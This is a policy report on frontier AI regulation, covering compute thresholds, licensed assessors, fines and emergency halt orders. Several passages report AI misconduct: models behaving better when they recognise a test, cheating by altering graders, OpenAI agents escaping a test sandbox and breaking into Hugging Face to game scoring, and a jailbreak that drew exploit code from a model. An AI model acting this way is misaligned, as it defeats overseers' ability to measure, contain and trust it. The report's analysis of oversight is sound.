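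Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, so a company with revenue of $1.7 billion a year can reach the top tier. Ripon Advance reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, describes the bill's targets as a "handful of companies".

The June draft placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have been exempt from them. Counting development spending narrows this gap but does not close it, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to fall into the two upper tiers. A company that spends $8 billion on a secret model and earns $20 million stays in the lowest tier. It needs no safety plan or auditor, and it does not have to report on the model until release.

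Legislators use a compute threshold because a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangers until the model exists. The FRONTIER Act also counts later training, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 puts the model above the threshold.

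The main weakness of a compute threshold is that better methods need fewer operations, which also shrinks a levy on training. If the number needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the threshold in three years and be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient methods. But it only allows the threshold to be raised. Better methods would usually call for a lower one, so the Under Secretary would lack the power to carry out the instruction. Sanders's bill, by contrast, requires a yearly adjustment.

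Officials can also tell little from the number of training operations about how a developer will use a model. The danger from a system that breaks into computers depends partly on how many copies run at once, what they can connect to and how long they work, none of which affects that number. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold, as it could to avoid a levy. The threshold still works as a first filter, provided officials can add a model that turns out to be dangerous. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it allows the European Commission to designate models below that threshold with similar capabilities.

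### What the tests look for

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving help, not otherwise publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased decisions, bad medical advice or falls in share prices.

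The bill would require large developers to state in their safety plans which abilities would be dangerous, how they check for them and how the results affect their decisions to release a model or use it internally. It doesn't list the tests a developer must run. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

Critics of the industry want officials to have a larger role. ARI (2026), the group that proposed the 25% tax credit, joined other organisations in a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to make audits mandatory and independent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, suggests how officials might do this. It lists no author or organisation, so its backers are unknown. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories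 and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be based on the one that governs laboratories handling dangerous germs. The proposal is unrelated to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample of the plan a developer might write for itself, based mainly on the EU's code of practice.

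Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass by following it. For a very large developer, a licensed outside organisation assesses whether the precautions are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk once both probability and size are taken into account.

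This second standard is more demanding but hard to apply. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, less than the benefits, so on a plain reading the model passes. An auditor who puts the chance at 10% gets an expected harm of $100 billion and fails the same model. The auditor's judgement therefore depends on the same disputed probability that makes a corrective tax hard to set.

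A test before release may also come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. Companies usually run their most capable models internally before customers see them. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use as well as release, although its first detailed check comes after training has begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

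### Who tests, and who pays them

Developers know their models best and can test them most cheaply, but they have a reason to stop testing when more tests might delay a release. A law can bring in outsiders by requiring developers to hire private assessors or by sending in government staff.

Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) assess very large developers. An applicant for a licence submits a plan that sets out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would have faults corrected. The Under Secretary grants the licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan is adequate. An IVO gets access to the staff, systems and unredacted records of the developer it assesses. It reports at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the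 developer can't soften the findings before officials read them.

This arrangement would take a long time to start. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have up to a year to hire an IVO, counted from the day the first one able to take a client is licensed. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the first licence followed at the end of that year, a developer could wait until the end of 2028. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The bill charges large developers a fee for the register but provides no money for licensing and supervising IVOs.

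The developer chooses and pays its assessor, as companies usually do with their financial auditors. In both cases, an assessor that upsets its client may lose the next contract. The problem is worse in AI because there are so few clients. If two IVOs share the work of five developers, one of the IVOs has at most two clients, and losing either could halve its income.

The FRONTIER Act includes several defences:

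- A large developer may not make its yearly auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- IVOs have to disclose their sources of income and conflicts of interest.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice.
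- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reports every year on whether IVOs are still independent.

Another provision generally bars victims of a catastrophe from suing a licensed IVO. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly approved a model would owe nothing even if the model caused a billion dollars of property damage. The immunity makes small organisations more willing to assess frontier models, which few would do if one accident could bankrupt them. But it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and if only two IVOs are licensed, revoking one licence may leave several developers without an assessor.

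A stronger remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund, as tobacco companies do for their regulator, and for officials to assign the assessors, so that developers don't choose the assessors they pay for. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar arrangement. Under her framework, a new authority funded by fees from AI companies would manage federal testing, and high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

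Government testers do not depend on developers for business, and they can use secret information about weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

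If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but it makes safety depend on the agency's staffing. If five models arrive in a month and the agency has people to test three, two could be released without a full review. The US testing centre, with its $10 million budget, would be in an even weaker position. Senator Maria Cantwell also wants a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Any such plan needs money for testers as well as the legal power to test.

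The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Someone who works in the building every day can see which tests a team dropped and which warnings it ignored, which a twice-yearly visitor would probably miss. But examiners may grow close to the people they watch, or hope to work for them, so moving examiners regularly between companies would be sensible.

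### What the public sees

Publishing test results makes them more useful to other developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of an IVO's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or reveal how it prevents harm, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The Under Secretary can review a redaction that seems too broad. Officials can see the full report, but the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request.

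Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. But if a developer is allowed to redact its methods of preventing harm from the published reports, its rivals may be unable to copy them. The reports would therefore do less to spread good defences than a research grant that requires publication. They would be more useful to customers, investors and journalists, who could see whether an assessor had found serious faults.

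The Under Secretary would have to keep incident reports confidential, restricting them to staff with a specific need to know. The Under Secretary would publish only anonymous totals and summaries, in a yearly report to Congress and the president starting by January 2028. A fault that one company reports could therefore go unfixed for months in other companies' models that share it. Officials could reduce that risk by privately warning all developers as soon as one reports a new kind of failure.

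### What follows a bad result

If an IVO finds that a developer's precautions are inadequate, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to reply in writing, saying what it has done or intends to do. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

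The FRONTIER Act does not itself require a developer to correct a fault that is serious but not imminent. It leaves the Under Secretary to decide in regulations when corrections are compulsory. The developer must respond to the IVO, but the bill sets no specific penalty for responding that it will do nothing. By contrast, a developer can be fined directly for breaking its own published safety plan. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their plans, and the minimum requirements would have to prevent that.

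Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that refuses for 90 days to hire an IVO would owe at most $90 million. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, that is about 0.14% of a year's revenue.

A $90 million fine deters a developer only if breaking the rule would gain it less than that. If an assessment costs $20 million, a rational company complies, because refusing would save much less than the fine. But suppose complying would delay a new model by 90 days, and the model would raise revenue by 1%. Revenue over 90 days is about $16 billion, so the delay would cost about $160 million in sales, and the company would do better to release the model and pay the fine. If it thought it had only a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine would fall to $45 million, and a 0.3% gain in revenue would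 make the violation worthwhile.

Penalties for simultaneous violations add up, so five violations over 90 days could cost the company up to $450 million, still only 0.7% of the year's revenue. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which orders the company to comply and does not let it pay to carry on. That is probably the more effective sanction for the richest developers. The EU AI Act instead ties fines to company size, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For the same company, that would be $1.95 billion, more than 20 times the American maximum for a single violation over 90 days.

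Some proposals attach a bigger consequence to a failed test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the government block a model, which could cost its developer far more than any of the fines above. They also want to place AI companies under a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

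### Which duties are already law

So far, the federal government has relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

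States have gone further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as frontier-safety laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to replace. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

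Two California bills focus on auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Because certification would have been voluntary, it would have attracted mainly companies that expected to pass. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would make auditors easier to trust but would not require any developer to hire one.

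The EU AI Act comes closest to directly requiring developers to test their models. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also document that testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Providers can do much of this themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act focuses less on individual tests than on who checks the company.

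The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly. The plan includes a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no thresholds or starting date. On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. One recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Without such protection, a company may choose not to report them.

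The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee but had not become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote of the full House in December. But the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes.

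Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. The new majority may favour tougher rules, but the Associated Press expects them to be hard to pass, partly because Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry.

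### When the score is wrong

All these laws assume that a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. A capable model may detect a test from clues such as an artificial scenario or a conveniently placed password, and behave better than it otherwise would. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they recognise an evaluation.

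A model that recognises when it is being tested can score much better than it should. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers who run 1,000 trials would see about 20 failures instead of 100, and report a rate of 2%. Running more trials would make them more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

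Testers can make their tests look more like real use, but it is probably better to monitor models during real use. The FRONTIER Act points in that direction by requiring continuous assessment that covers internal use. It also treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if the model does it outside a test, to get around controls, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Monitoring has limits too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

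A reporting duty may make the problem worse if developers respond carelessly. A company that wants fewer incidents to report can train its model against every escape attempt it detects. The model may stop trying to escape, or it may learn to try only when it is unlikely to be detected. Either would produce the same drop in reports, so an assessor needs to know how the developer reduced its incidents as well as how many it had.

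A model can also score higher than its abilities warrant by cheating, for example by finding the answer key to a programming test or altering the program that marks its work. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did not treat its estimates of the model's abilities as robust, because cheating had affected the results.

Testers have no obviously correct way to count a cheat. If a model solves 50 tasks out of 100 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 35, its score is 65% if cheats count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 59% if the testers discard those tasks. A law that imposed duties above a score of 60% would cover the model only under the first method. Counting cheats as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes may overstate it. Testers can reduce the problem by reading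 records of how the model reached its answers, preventing it from accessing the program that marks them, and reporting the score under each method. Cheating is also worth recording separately, because a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

### When the test does the harm

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a safety test can itself be dangerous. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards to reveal the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation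 was scored so that they could get round it.

A duty to report incidents would have helped only after OpenAI knew what had happened. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, so the deadline would have fallen on about 23 July. The break-in would probably count as a loss of control, which the bill requires developers to report but doesn't define.

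Compulsory testing could make such accidents more frequent, because testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. If each hazardous test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, and five developers each run 20 tests a year, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% a year. Doubling the number of tests raises it to about 18%. The tests may still be worth running, since an untested model can cause the same harm after release, but the law should treat them as a hazardous activity with its own safety rules.

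OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on that post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company accepted that it could not rely on isolation alone. It rebuilt its research systems so that frontier training environments have no live internet connection and sit behind several layers of barriers. It also built a central control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, two months after the break-in, a research model in training had used a configuration fault to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

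These are the company's claims about its own systems, so an outside assessor would have to check them. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. A model cut off from the internet may recognise a test more easily, and the test may miss abilities that depend on outside tools. Testers could keep some of the realism without risking outsiders' computers by using realistic copies of websites and company networks inside a sealed system. These copies are expensive to build, so there is a case for one shared government facility, such as those in Jayapal's framework, instead of a separate one at every company.

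The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects that a developer's safety plan must cover. They include protecting a model from theft and responding to incidents, but not isolating a model during training or testing. The Under Secretary could require isolation by regulation, and could forbid tests with reduced safeguards until an assessor has inspected the test site.

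## Ordering one developer to stop

A halt order requires one named developer to stop training, releasing or serving a model. Officials may need one when a model is already dangerous and they don't have time to wait for an assessor's report or a fine. The order suits a danger that comes from one company's model or conduct. If every leading developer creates the same danger, halting one leaves the others free to continue, and only a pause that binds them all would deal with it.

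### What an order has to settle

| Part | What the law or the order has to settle |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Which official may give the order, and under which law |
| Trigger | What has to happen first, such as a death, an escape or an assessor's warning |
| Evidence | What the official must establish, write down and show to the developer |
| Scope | Whether the developer must stop training, releasing the model, or giving some or all users access |
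| Duration | When the order ends if nobody renews it |
| Condition for lifting | What the developer can do to end it sooner |
| Court review | Which court can cancel the order, how soon, and whether it applies in the meantime |

Officials can reasonably act on thin evidence if an order lasts a week, because a mistake would do little harm, but an order with no end date needs stronger evidence. The order's scope has to match the danger. Cutting off users stops outsiders from misusing a model, but the developer can still run it internally and train its successor. Stopping a training run doesn't affect models that customers already use.

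### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

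Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who says the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. After hours of argument, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

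The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

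Talks in Washington stalled on 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

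### The law behind the letter

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and the Commerce Department can apply them to a single company through an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawfare explains that the letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is how an export letter could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

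Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown set out on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

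The Mayer Brown lawyers identify three new steps in the letter. First, the department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, which it had never done. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

Second, the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

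Third, the department used a rule about particular countries' spies to restrict all foreigners. According to Harvard Law Review, this is odd, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Lawfare considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The case for the order, as Loveless gives it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that it is prudent to stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. That is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress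 had given the department that power.

### What triggered it, and on what evidence

The administration said it acted because of the jailbreak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its defences.

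Officials also feared that China would copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

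Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter contained no details of the danger, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models on this standard would stop nearly all new releases. Even so, the company wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

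Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, several of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had given her the report and is the source of most of the public evidence, and it had a lot to gain from being believed. But officials have published nothing to rebut that evidence, and based on what is public, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown.

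The worry about foreign access is a stronger but separate reason. Anthropic could repair a jailbreak in two weeks, but repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not settle whether a Korean company should have Mythos. Because the letter did not specify which problem it addressed, Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government.

According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials would have gained more by getting CAISI's opinion of the Amazon report before they sent the letter.

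### Scope, duration and the terms of release

The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not cut off foreigners alone, so an American company with only American staff also lost Fable 5. Officials who want a narrow order therefore need to know what the developer can do within hours. Anthropic could probably have blocked a category of requests, or all new accounts, faster than it could have checked the nationalities of hundreds of millions of users. The wording that News Times quotes did not restrict training, so Anthropic remained free to build a more capable successor.

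The letter was to remain in force "until further notice". It set out how to apply for a licence but did not specify a fault to correct. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. The two sides eventually settled for less than that. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

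Anthropic also made wider promises to give the government earlier access to powerful models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. DW, citing a letter that Reuters saw, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other terms. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion when he announced the withdrawal.

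Some of these promises may be worth having, and Anthropic says they build on nearly two years of cooperation. But a company that is losing sales every day will agree to many demands in order to reopen. If the order does not state what will end it, officials can ask for things that have little to do with the original fault.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the first legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June, the company sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

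Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore left open whether a model is controlled technology and whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. The department could send a similar letter to another developer and face the same arguments. The firm's later article, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treats the dispute as paused rather than settled.

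### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Two American bills and one European law contain powers written for AI. The most detailed is Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would also license outside assessors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could be total or limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could apply only while a specified safeguard is missing.

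The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must show it the evidence, prove that the evidence is adequate, and decide within 30 days of the request.
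3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts.
4. To continue, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

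The trigger is the weakest part because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one and sets no minimum probability. A risk is arguably present as soon as a dangerous model exists, so the word "imminent" may add little.

Under the bill's definition, an official in the June case would have had to argue that the jailbreak could contribute to a cyberattack large enough to count as catastrophic. Anthropic's reply, that other AI models could find the same flaws, might not have been enough, because the bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source *other than* a foundation model. Foundation models are the kind of general-purpose model that Anthropic and its competitors sell. A developer would have a stronger defense if it could show that the flaws were already in a public database.

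No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If Lutnick had used this procedure on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, he could have taken until 12 July to decide. The actual shutdown ended on 30 June, so a judge would probably never have considered the evidence, just as none did in the Legion case.

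### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as H.R. 9917, still in committee.

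It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The Secretary can act only after an incident in which a system resisted a shutdown instruction, hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursued a goal that nobody intended, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour.

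This trigger is both too narrow and too wide. The Secretary could not stop a model that an assessor had found able to help build a biological weapon, because no incident would have occurred yet. The June jailbreak would not have counted either. But the trigger could cover a coding assistant that cheats on its tests instead of fixing a program, since it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal and millions of people may use such assistants. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

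The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) connects the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that the activity no longer counted as testing once the agents had left the controlled environment, but the text does not settle the point. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so its drafters could not have had that finding in mind.

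A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't make it wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could reach a judge weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order has no time limit and the bill sets no condition for lifting it, so a company that lost in court could remain shut down indefinitely.

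### The European Commission's power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

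This power is better suited to a slow dispute than to an emergency. It offers a way to settle, which the June letter lacked, but sets no timetable. It also applies only to the European market, so the Commission could keep a model away from 450 million people while its developer went on training it in California.

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | EU AI Act (in force) |
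|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Restriction is necessary and appropriate |
| Evidence | Preliminary basis first, then a written finding | A determination, reported to Congress | Developer's documents or the AI Office's own evaluation |
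| Scope | Training, release or internal use, in whole or part | Running the system and users' access to it | Availability in the EU |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | No fixed limit |
| Condition for lifting | The order must state it | None stated | None stated, but commitments can settle the matter |
| Court review | District court in Washington, after a final order | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | EU courts |
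| Highest fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What defiance would cost

A company that ignored an order for a year would owe up to $7.3 billion under the AI Kill Switch Act ($20 million a day for 365 days), or up to $3.65 billion under the FRONTIER Act. For the company in the earlier example, with yearly revenue of $65 billion, fines of $20 million a day would exceed the EU maximum of $1.95 billion on the 98th day.

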